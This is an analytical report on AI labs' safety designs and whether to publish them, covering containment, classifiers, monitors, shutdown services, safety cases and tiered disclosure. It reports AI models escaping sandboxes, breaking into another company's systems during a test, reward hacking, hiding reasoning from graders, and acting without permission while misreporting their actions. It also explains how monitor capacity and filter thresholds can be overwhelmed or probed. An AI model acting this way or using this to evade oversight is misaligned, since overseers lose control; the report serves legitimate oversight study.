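# Publishing Designs for Safe AI Systems: Who Should Receive the Details of How Advanced Models Are Controlled

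## What a full safety design contains and who could receive it

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that develop them, called labs here, train each model to behave as intended, limit what it can access, filter requests and answers, monitor what the model does, and keep people on hand to stop it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that developers typically combine such measures as complementary layers and vary the mix depending on how they release a model and which attackers they expect. Labs have described many of these layers publicly, but critics complain that no lab has published a full account of how its layers fit together and why they are enough together.

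Engineers call this layering "defence in depth". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea from fields such as cybersecurity and cites the US nuclear regulator's principle that no single layer should be relied on alone, however strong.

### The components

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, divide the components into alignment practices, which shape how the model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations by a hostile user or a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intent). They make this distinction because they expect details of safeguards to expose more weaknesses than details of alignment practices.

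Alignment practices are mostly training methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which is to obtain reliable judgements of the model's outputs, using AI systems to point out flaws that people would miss, train the model on those judgements, and then look for unusual situations in which it would still behave badly. A persistent problem is reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward without doing the intended task. Training also doesn't prevent every failure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which are attempts to get a model past its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still need to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

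Containment limits what a model can reach. The usual tool is a sandbox, a closed software environment with few privileges. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three nested barriers around research work: sandboxes, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI relies on containment most during training, when it is least sure of the model's behaviour. It rebuilt these barriers after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

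Blocking filters check requests and answers. A typical filter is a classifier, a program that scores text or the model's internal activity for signs of harm and stops the exchange when the score is too high. For Astra, OpenAI used classifiers to back up the model's own refusals, and a slower search for patterns of abuse to back up the classifiers. Access rules also limit what some users can do. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, and at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

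Monitoring tracks a model's behaviour over many steps and usually produces an alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages. Classifiers that need little computing power check every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more computing power and examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Such a system works better on some models than on others, because a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

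Human response to an alert is of little use unless somebody has the authority to stop the system. Under the rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together, and those teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response can also take weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how the company withdrew internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its tests had missed, then built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

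### The four parts of a full design

A full safety design, or blueprint, lists the components and describes how they connect and what happens when one fails. It also includes an argument that together the components are enough to keep the system safe. The list is the easiest part to write and the least informative.

A safety system can fail because of how its components are connected, as an incident in September 2026 shows. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an internal OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. Amid confusion about whether it should have stopped, they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. An accurate list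 of OpenAI's components that day would have included containment, a monitor and a reviewer, but it would not have shown that there was no working link from the alert to the off switch.

OpenAI has since built one. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that the company announced in November 2026. Each research job has an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. When a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests from the job, and output ends within 35 seconds. The mechanism does not depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often.

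Control Room also illustrates the third part of a design, its behaviour under failure. If the service becomes unavailable, it "fails closed", meaning that no research job gets any further output from a model. Failing open would keep research running without the protection. Either choice can be defensible for a given component, but readers need to know which one the lab made to tell whether an outage would stop the work or leave it unprotected. OpenAI gives the general principle that when one layer fails, others prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. A full design would name the layer that takes over for each failure.

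The last part, the argument for sufficiency, is the hardest. Suppose a filter and a monitor each stop nine in ten harmful attempts when tested separately. If they fail for unrelated reasons, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. If whatever fools the filter also fools the monitor, one in ten gets through and the monitor adds nothing. Separate tests can't establish which is true. Shah and colleagues raise a similar problem, that an AI monitor might be misaligned and fail to report the model it watches. For misuse, they propose writing out in detail why a set of measures should be enough, identifying the assumptions the argument depends on, and having a red team (people authorised to attack the system so that the lab can repair it) try to break those assumptions.

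Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, finds a wider version of the same gap. Developers run many kinds of safety test, but the results come in incompatible forms, and there is no agreed rule for deriving a system's safety from the properties of its parts.

### Documents that resemble a full design

Labs and researchers already publish several kinds of document that cover some of this ground.

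A safety framework is a lab's policy on which risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Safety frameworks give rules for deciding how much protection a model needs, but an engineer could not use them to reconstruct the protection of any particular model.

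A system card accompanies one model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Within a month of releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) had corrected the card's figures on a health benchmark and added appendices on two related models and a new agent product. A card can list every component and give pages of results without explaining how an alert gets from the monitor to a person.

The safety case comes closest to a full design. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a report that makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives a compact example. In debate training, copies of a model criticise each other's answers before a judge. The developer must defend four claims:

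1. Training has roughly reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy.
2. In that state the model makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will not drift past a fixed limit during use.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The argument fails if any one claim fails. The fourth claim depends as much on the model's environment as on the model itself, because the same error rate is more dangerous in a system with internet access than in an isolated one.

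A good safety case would therefore supply the last part of a full design and draw on the other three, but it need not contain them. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" case, which rests on evidence that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Such a case can succeed without any safeguards, and a reader would learn nothing from it about how the lab controls a more capable model.

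The term "safety case" also covers documents of very different quality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers in established industries develop a safety case from the first design until the system's retirement. It finds that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at release, and it warns of "paper safety", where the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* noted that the company's guidelines covered only one stage of training, not the model's later use. Six weeks later, according to Raj, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs AI agents. Either the practice matured very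 quickly or the term now covers something lighter, and an outsider cannot tell which from the name alone.

Research papers on a single technique are the least like a full safety design. Zhao proposes a machine-readable label for each safety result and rules for combining the labels. For example, if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, a cautious rule gives the pair 0.6. This helps people build safety arguments, but they could not work out any lab's system from it. Shah and colleagues cover nearly every component named above, but their paper is not a full design either. They call it "a roadmap rather than a solution" because it sets out what Google DeepMind intends to research.

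### Four levels of detail and five recipients

A lab can describe any component at four levels of detail: that it exists, how it connects to the others, its operating settings, and its artefacts. Settings include thresholds, time limits and staffing. Artefacts include code, test data and model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it.

Take an invented lab whose AI agents write software for its own staff, with a monitor that reads their sessions.

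| Level | What the lab would disclose about the monitor |
|---|---|
| Existence | The lab monitors its coding agents, and people review the alerts. |
| Connections | A small classifier reads every session and passes suspicious ones to a larger model. The larger model alerts an engineer, who can halt the session through a separate stop service. If the monitor goes down, the stop service halts all sessions. |
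| Settings | The agents run 100,000 sessions in an eight-hour shift. The classifier passes on 2 per cent of them, and the larger model raises an alert on 1 per cent of those. One engineer is on duty and needs 20 minutes for each alert. |
| Artefacts | The classifier's code and weights, the larger model's instructions, and the 200 staged sessions on which the lab tested the monitor. |

Someone who knows only that the monitor exists can do little more than hold the lab to its word. An engineer who knew how the parts of the design connect could look for a missing connection like the one OpenAI discovered in September.

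The settings let a reader work out whether the engineer can keep up with the alerts. The classifier passes on 2,000 sessions per shift and the larger model raises 20 alerts, which take the engineer 400 of the 480 minutes available. If the agents' work tripled, there would be 60 alerts needing 1,200 minutes, and most would go unread. The first two rows of the table would still be accurate, but most of the protection would be gone. With the artefacts, an outsider could run the monitor, measure how many of the staged sessions it catches, and judge whether those sessions resemble real ones.

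Actual documents mix the levels. OpenAI's account of its monitoring in August 2026 included connections (which teams an alert reaches) and settings (the 30-minute limit), but not the classifiers.

The possible recipients differ in what they could do with a safety design. The public includes users, journalists and attackers, and Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models might also exploit what a lab discloses. Rival labs could copy a good safeguard, which matters to everyone because, as Shah and colleagues observe, an attacker blocked by strong protections at one developer can switch to a less secure system. Vetted researchers, outside specialists whom the lab has checked and bound to conditions, look for weaknesses that its own staff have missed. Auditors test the lab's claims against its records and reach a verdict. Embedded evaluators are auditors who work inside the lab with continuing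 access to its systems and staff. Governments include regulators that receive reports, such as the EU's AI Office, and state bodies that test models themselves, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Four levels of detail and five recipients give twenty combinations for the invented monitor, and a hundred for a system with five kinds of component. The question of whether to publish concerns only one recipient, the public, and doesn't specify the level of detail. Two people who both want the lab to publish its monitor may therefore disagree completely about what to release, if one means the first row of the table and the other means the last. Tiered disclosure means giving different recipients different levels of detail about the same system. Redaction, which means removing passages before a document is released, is one way to produce the less detailed versions from the full one.

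The choice made in one cell also limits the choices in others. Rival labs and governments receive whatever the public receives. Sharing artefacts also reveals much of the rest of the design, since a skilled reader of the code can work out many of the connections and settings. A lab can widen access later but cannot take information back, so it has a reason to stagger what it releases. For some facts about internal models, Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

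## Whether any lab has published a full design

Critics who complain that no lab has published a full safety design may mean that none exists, that labs have designs but keep them secret, or that outsiders cannot check what labs publish. A single document could disprove the claim that no design exists, but a lab could publish thousands of pages that outsiders still have no way to check.

### Who makes each claim

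The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, comes closest to saying that no design exists. In July 2026 its reviewers judged the companies' attempts to keep very advanced AI under control "entirely inadequate". OpenAI conceded part of the point in September 2026, when it published guidelines for safety cases and said that it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that nobody, including OpenAI, fully knows how to make a safety case.

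In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, worried more narrowly about the lack of detailed public plans. His complaint leaves open whether labs had better plans in private. OpenAI, at least, probably has unpublished safety arguments, since it requires safety cases for research jobs that run AI agents and Raj doesn't mention OpenAI releasing them.

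Several sources raise concerns about how well outsiders can check AI labs' work. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the news site TechCrunch pointed out that third parties could not verify figures OpenAI had published on its models' progress because they came from the company's internal code. Outside assessors have begun working inside OpenAI, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who considers their access very narrow. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" and calls for independent verification.

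### What the AI Safety Index measured

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence ran up to 3 June 2026 and included public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each area and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept each reviewer's marks confidential. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+.

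All nine companies did worst in "existential safety", which concerns AI that could cause human extinction or permanently escape human control. In the table of grades in the executive summary, Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest mark, a D+, Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six companies have an F. The table is a better guide than the text below it, which says that no company exceeds C-. That is true, but it wrongly suggests that at least one company earned a C-.

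A low grade in this area doesn't show that a company has no design. The area has four indicators: the company's strategy for existential safety, its internal monitoring and control, its technical safety research, and its support for outside safety research. Only the strategy indicator covers anything like a plan, though the monitoring indicator includes some of a design's components. A company could publish an excellent design and still lose marks for giving outside researchers little help, or raise its grade by funding more research without explaining how its safeguards fit together.

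The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letters. They gave credit for Anthropic's classifiers, Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions on loss of control. These are all components or promises about components. The reviewers also questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and on reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), objecting that "detection is not prevention". This objection is partly about missing connections between components, because detecting a harmful act doesn't prevent it unless something stops the act in time.

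In its recommendations, the Future of Life Institute identified other similar gaps. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. OpenAI's leadership could override its internal safety advisory group, and the institute wanted the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before giving staff broad access to a model. The institute also recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full safety framework, which none of them had done.

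Labs did much better on "information sharing", where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-. The ten indicators in that area include the standing instructions a company gives its model, its description of how the model should behave, its reporting of incidents and its positions on regulation. None measures whether the company has explained its safety system as a whole. This helps explain how a lab can be fairly open by industry standards and still face the complaint that it has no public design.

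In its short summary of the results, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to use the index to put reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards. That is a legitimate aim, but it is a reason to read the companies' documents as well as the grades. The evidence also ended before the Hugging Face incident in July, so the grades don't reflect the incident or anything OpenAI disclosed because of it.

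Earlier editions used stronger language about the absence of a plan. In July 2025, when no company scored above a D for existential safety, one reviewer wrote that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable. The December 2025 edition found that no company had shown a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. By July 2026, the institute acknowledged "constructive attempts" but reported that its reviewers found them inadequate. The best grade rose only from D to D+, which is too small a change to mean much, but the new wording suggests that the argument had moved somewhat from whether labs had plans to whether those plans were adequate.

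### The plans that labs published in 2025

Google DeepMind's long 2025 technical paper, by Shah and colleagues, has the widest scope. It addresses both misuse by people and misalignment in the model. Against misuse, it proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities, restrict access to them, protect the model from theft and monitor how people use it. Against misalignment, it proposes training the model to behave well, and using monitoring and access control to limit the harm if that training fails.

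Those two lines of defence are the start of a design, because the paper explains what each set of measures is for and which one takes over when the other fails. But the paper only briefly outlines how the pieces could be combined into a safety case. It describes what Google DeepMind thinks a safe system would need, but does not state whether its own model, Gemini, has those things.

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a different approach in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutters. Because the first attempt to train an aligned model may fail, developers would examine the trained model with several largely independent kinds of audit, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. Monitoring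 after release could catch problems the audits had missed.

Of the 2025 plans, Bowman's is the clearest about failure, because most of it covers what developers should do when something goes wrong. Its weakness is that it relies on the audits being "independent", and audits that share a blind spot may protect little better than one. Retraining a model until it passes the audits may also make it better at passing them without making it better aligned. The essay was also a researcher's proposal, not a description of the system Anthropic was using.

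Anthropic's official policy came closer to promising an argument that its safeguards were sufficient. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" about misalignment. The case would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The comparison also lists who reviews serious cases at each company. Anthropic sends them to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. Google DeepMind sends them to internal safety councils, and OpenAI sends them to its advisory group and board committee. An outsider could learn from documents like these who approves the safeguards more easily than how the safeguards work together.

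Later in 2025, Anthropic published an argument of roughly this kind. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, it argued that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of its model Claude Opus 4 taking misaligned actions that contributed to a catastrophe. The report covered only what the model might do on its own initiative. It left out misuse by people, and the filters and access rules meant to prevent it.

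### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI published much more about its safety system in the months after the Hugging Face incident. Its guidelines of 28 September concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. The guidelines list what it should cover under technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

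Some of OpenAI's technical advice is specific. The Indian Express reports that the company wants developers to review their training data with both AI agents and people, and to penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. It also wants them to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level at which this blocks further progress. OpenAI advises against showing automated graders the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. It also recommends keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

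The guidelines also describe some connections. A monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm. That link had failed at OpenAI eight days earlier. thezvi says the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve a training run. The guidelines also ask staff to record their dissent in advance, by imagining how the run might go wrong, and to keep the ability to pause the run or return to an earlier version of the model.

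OpenAI's guidelines are a good specification for a safety case, but they describe what developers must show without showing it. To learn the design itself, a reader would need the completed documentation for at least one training run, including the risks that remained and the reasons for accepting them.

thezvi welcomes the guidelines and thinks that they would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if it carried them out in full. He nevertheless doubts that doing everything on the list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the habit of enumerating risks, which protects only against the risks that somebody has thought of. Another is how OpenAI counts incidents. He would record one as soon as a model intended or attempted a prohibited act, even if a safeguard blocked the attempt or the model gave up for tactical reasons. This is a useful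 correction. If a lab counts only successful escapes, a model that tries to escape every day from a strong sandbox has the same record as a model that never tries.

### The strongest counterexample

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, comes closer to a full design than the September guidelines do. It covers a model's whole life and mostly describes what OpenAI says it does now, whereas the guidelines covered one stage of training and mostly described what developers ought to do. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the November post as OpenAI's first systematic account of how it manages risk from research through internal use to public release.

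OpenAI sorts its protections into four layers and explains how their roles change over three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test a model behind barriers that cut it off from the internet. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家 reports that the model can then reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. Containment can do less when a model needs all that access to be useful, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. It watches especially for attempts to get around security restrictions or send sensitive data to unapproved destinations. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use the model.

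A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This rule addresses part of the Future of Life Institute's complaint that OpenAI evaluated internal risks too late. Lehane had already reported a similar rule for Astra, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI deployed it more broadly inside the company.

The post also explains in part how OpenAI prepares for containment failures. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach. If containment still fails, OpenAI relies on its other layers and on Control Room. After a model got past the network restrictions in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

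The post's argument for sufficiency is incomplete. OpenAI says that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is the right question, and many safety documents don't address it for the combination. But the post doesn't give the reasons behind OpenAI's judgements, including how much protection is enough, how likely the layers are to fail together, or what result would send a model back to the previous stage. The description of oversight is also loose, since OpenAI's internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, so some could go unreviewed.

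The published plans compare with the four parts of a full design as follows.

| Document | Components | Connections | What happens when one fails | Why the whole is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Nearly all, as areas of research | Two lines of defence against misalignment | Monitoring and access control should limit harm if training fails | A brief outline of possible safety cases |
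| Bowman's "bumpers", 2025 | Training, audits, monitoring after release | Audit results decide whether developers retrain | Find the cause, go back and try again | Depends on the audits being largely independent |
| OpenAI's guidelines, September 2026 | Alignment training, containment and monitoring, for reinforcement learning only | Alerts reach a person and pause the run; senior staff approve each run | Pause, return to an earlier version, investigate | A list of what a safety case should cover |
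| OpenAI's post, November 2026 | Four layers across three stages | A safety review between stages; a central service that stops research jobs | Other layers should prevent, limit or reveal the harm | A statement that OpenAI evaluates the combination |

The last column is the weakest in every row. The November post is the strongest overall because it describes a system in use and covers the widest span of a model's life. It shows that at least one lab has published something about how its safeguards fit together, but not that any lab has published a full design.

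### Whether the pieces add up

OpenAI might reply that nobody should expect one document to contain a full design. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, states that it and the older *Preparedness Framework* "together describe OpenAI's practices". A reader could add the system cards, the August rules on alerts, the safeguards for Astra, the September guidelines, the description of Control Room and the November post. These would describe every kind of component and many of the connections between them.

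They would even supply some evidence about sufficiency. In October, OpenAI reported that its expanded monitoring raised an alarm well before the agents had broken in when run on the records of the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, a test on a past incident cannot show how the system would handle a new kind of incident.

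Still, the documents together don't show how the systems they describe are connected. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could reach a danger threshold in one and not in the other. Raj reports that Control Room covers research infrastructure, while the systems that serve outside customers have their own means of taking a model down. An engineer could not tell from Raj's and IT之家's accounts which mechanism would stop a model that an employee was using with access to Slack and the company's code. OpenAI also says that it monitors frontier models in "most" deployment settings, including every internal one in which the model uses tools, which leaves open what happens in the rest.

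OpenAI also changed its safety system repeatedly between July and November 2026, so a reader who combines a rule from August with a mechanism from November may be describing a system that never existed. OpenAI could fix much of this without revealing anything new. A short index of the current documents, showing which rules replaced which and which system each document covers, would make the published material closer to a design.

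By June 2026, Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta had added detail on how it identifies risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Both frameworks are statements of policy, and the institute still wanted clearer decision-making authority from Google DeepMind and a way to audit Meta's framework. InfoCom reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws on the pace of frontier development, and the company announced a six-week delay to the first phase of training for new frontier models. A delay may give a lab time to improve its safeguards, but outsiders don't learn from it how those safeguards work.

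### Whether a fixed plan is the wrong demand

Some people in the field reply that critics are asking for the wrong thing. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023) that a plan suits a problem where success depends on a known series of steps, and he did not think AI risk was like that. He preferred a playbook of actions that could each improve the odds, which people could choose from as the situation became clearer. OpenAI is similarly cautious about safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star." It doubts that developers can make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

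Recent events support this caution. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model it had released weeks before. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, the newer model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it would continue with tasks without asking for permission. A safety argument written for the earlier model could not simply have been reused for its successor, even though the two were closely related. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A design that relied on this year's monitors might therefore become less safe as models improve.

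But this is an argument against promising one design for all future models, and few critics need to ask for that. Hobbhahn wanted plans for AI systems that did not exist yet, and the playbook is a reasonable answer to him. Someone who asks for the full safety design of a particular model is asking about a system that is already running. On any given day, that system has a specific set of monitors and filters and a rule for what happens when one of them fails, and the lab's engineers need to know all of this. If the design changes next month, the lab can write a new version, as engineers in other industries do with the safety cases that Feakins and colleagues describe.

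OpenAI's own rules weaken the objection further. OpenAI requires safety cases for its research with AI agents, so it evidently believes its staff can write such arguments quickly and often. These cases may be less rigorous than those for a nuclear plant, but that wouldn't show that the task is impossible, and it would be a good reason to publish one with its weak points marked.

A playbook also needs rules for when to use each part. OpenAI took a step toward such rules on 30 November 2026, when it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A lab would then have to argue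 that its safeguards were sufficient each time it reached a threshold, but it would not need a fixed plan for every future model.

The scheme depends on outsiders being able to tell when a lab has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other evaluations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which OpenAI treats as a sign of greater capability. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that labs cannot easily compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two labs could therefore have equally capable models and disagree about whether either had reached the threshold. If each also calculates its score with private code, outsiders could not settle the disagreement.

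Flexibility has another drawback, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described as moving goalposts. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. A lab may revise a promise for a good reason, such as learning that an old threshold measured the wrong thing, or because keeping the promise has become burdensome. Readers have to take the lab's word for which it was unless the lab publishes every version of its design with the reasons for each change.

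## Whether publishing a safeguard's design weakens it

A lab might refuse to publish its complete safety design because the details could help people defeat the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the "transparency-security trade-off", in which openness makes accountability and collaboration possible but also exposes information to people who would use it to cause harm. Computer security specialists have argued about the trade-off for decades, and most now prefer open designs to secret ones. Whether their reasons apply to AI depends on how closely AI safeguards resemble ciphers or ordinary software.

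### The argument from computer security

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that lets people read the messages. Many people have to know how a widely used cipher works, so the enemy will probably learn its design eventually, perhaps by capturing a machine or bribing a clerk. An army that loses a key can quickly issue another, but replacing the whole cipher means new equipment and new training for everyone. Engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle and call the wider version of it "open design". They disparage reliance on a secret design as "security through obscurity".

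Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history. Combined with Kerckhoffs's principle, their account gives an argument for publication in five steps:

1. Attackers will probably learn the design eventually, whether or not the lab publishes it.
2. A lab that relies on secrecy will be too confident, because few people have looked for its mistakes.
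3. Publication brings in outsiders, who find mistakes that the lab's own staff missed.
4. The lab can repair those mistakes before attackers make much use of them.
5. The lab can still keep a small secret, like a key, and replace it if it leaks.

Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy makes an attacker's task harder, because the attacker must first work out how the system operates. But they argue that nobody knows how to build a perfect system, and that hiding imperfect ones has tended to leave them weaker over time.

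Anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from data about people, illustrates the value of outside scrutiny. Organisations once treated it as enough to justify publishing sensitive datasets. Researchers then identified individuals in data that AOL and Netflix had released, and later found weaknesses in every method they examined. Nobody found a complete fix, but organisations now seem more cautious about what they release. Scrutiny can therefore be useful even when it only teaches people to stop relying on a protection, although in this case it came too late for the people whose data was already public.

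Kerckhoffs's principle requires engineers to assume that attackers know a safeguard's design, but it doesn't require them to publish that design. A lab could follow the principle privately by giving its red team every detail of a safeguard and checking that the safeguard still works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend this kind of test for machine learning defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that a defender cannot reasonably expect its method to stay secret. Hall and colleagues also say that their principles don't require a developer to disclose every detail. The case for publication therefore rests mostly on the second, third and fourth steps, which concern what outsiders add and how quickly the lab can respond.

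Policy advisers have adopted the argument too. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that experience in computer security "strongly suggests" that security through obscurity will not work for AI. They make the point in one sentence and do not examine the analogy. Their practical advice is more careful. They think developers can safely publish general information about risks, especially those already demonstrated in other systems. But they want anyone who finds a specific vulnerability to warn those who can repair it before telling anyone else, a practice known as coordinated disclosure.

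Bommasani and colleagues also argue that AI companies disclose so little that they could become more open without losing any security. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they make public, supports this. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well their protective measures worked, and no company disclosed enough for outsiders to reproduce those measures. The index also asks about security practices, which its compilers believe companies could disclose with "minimal, if any, loss to security". These are good reasons to publish more, including descriptions of components and test results, but they don't show that a lab could safely publish a filter's settings or code.

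### What plays the part of the key

The fifth step of the argument requires something that works like a key. Carlini and colleagues write that a defender can reasonably keep information secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. They were writing about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system make mistakes, but both conditions suit any safeguard that outsiders can interact with.

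Parts of a safety design can pass both tests. A service that stops research jobs, such as OpenAI's Control Room, is ordinary software. People who send it commands can prove their identity with cryptographic keys, which a lab can replace within minutes. Sandboxes and network barriers are also ordinary software, and engineers have long experience building them so that they don't depend on a secret layout. A lab can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to these components almost unchanged.

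The principle is harder to apply to learned safeguards. A classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request, resembles a key in that it is a single number the lab can change at once. But the lab has little freedom in choosing it, because a stricter threshold blocks more innocent requests and a looser one lets more harmful requests through. Users can also infer something about the threshold from which of their requests the classifier blocks. The threshold therefore passes the first of the two tests only partly and may fail the second.

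The weights are an even worse candidate, because replacing them means training a new classifier, and one trained on the same examples might make many of the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which jailbreaks that worked against one language model also worked against many others. If models from different developers share weaknesses, two versions of the same lab's filter probably do too.

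Hall and colleagues point to a related difference between AI and ordinary security. A cipher's design is separate from the messages sent with it, but a learned system's design depends on its training data. Someone who studies a filter without its training examples therefore can't fully understand it. Yet a filter that blocks requests about weapons has to learn from examples of such requests, which a lab has good reason not to publish. Hall and colleagues treat the wider conflict between understanding AI systems and protecting their training data as an open problem.

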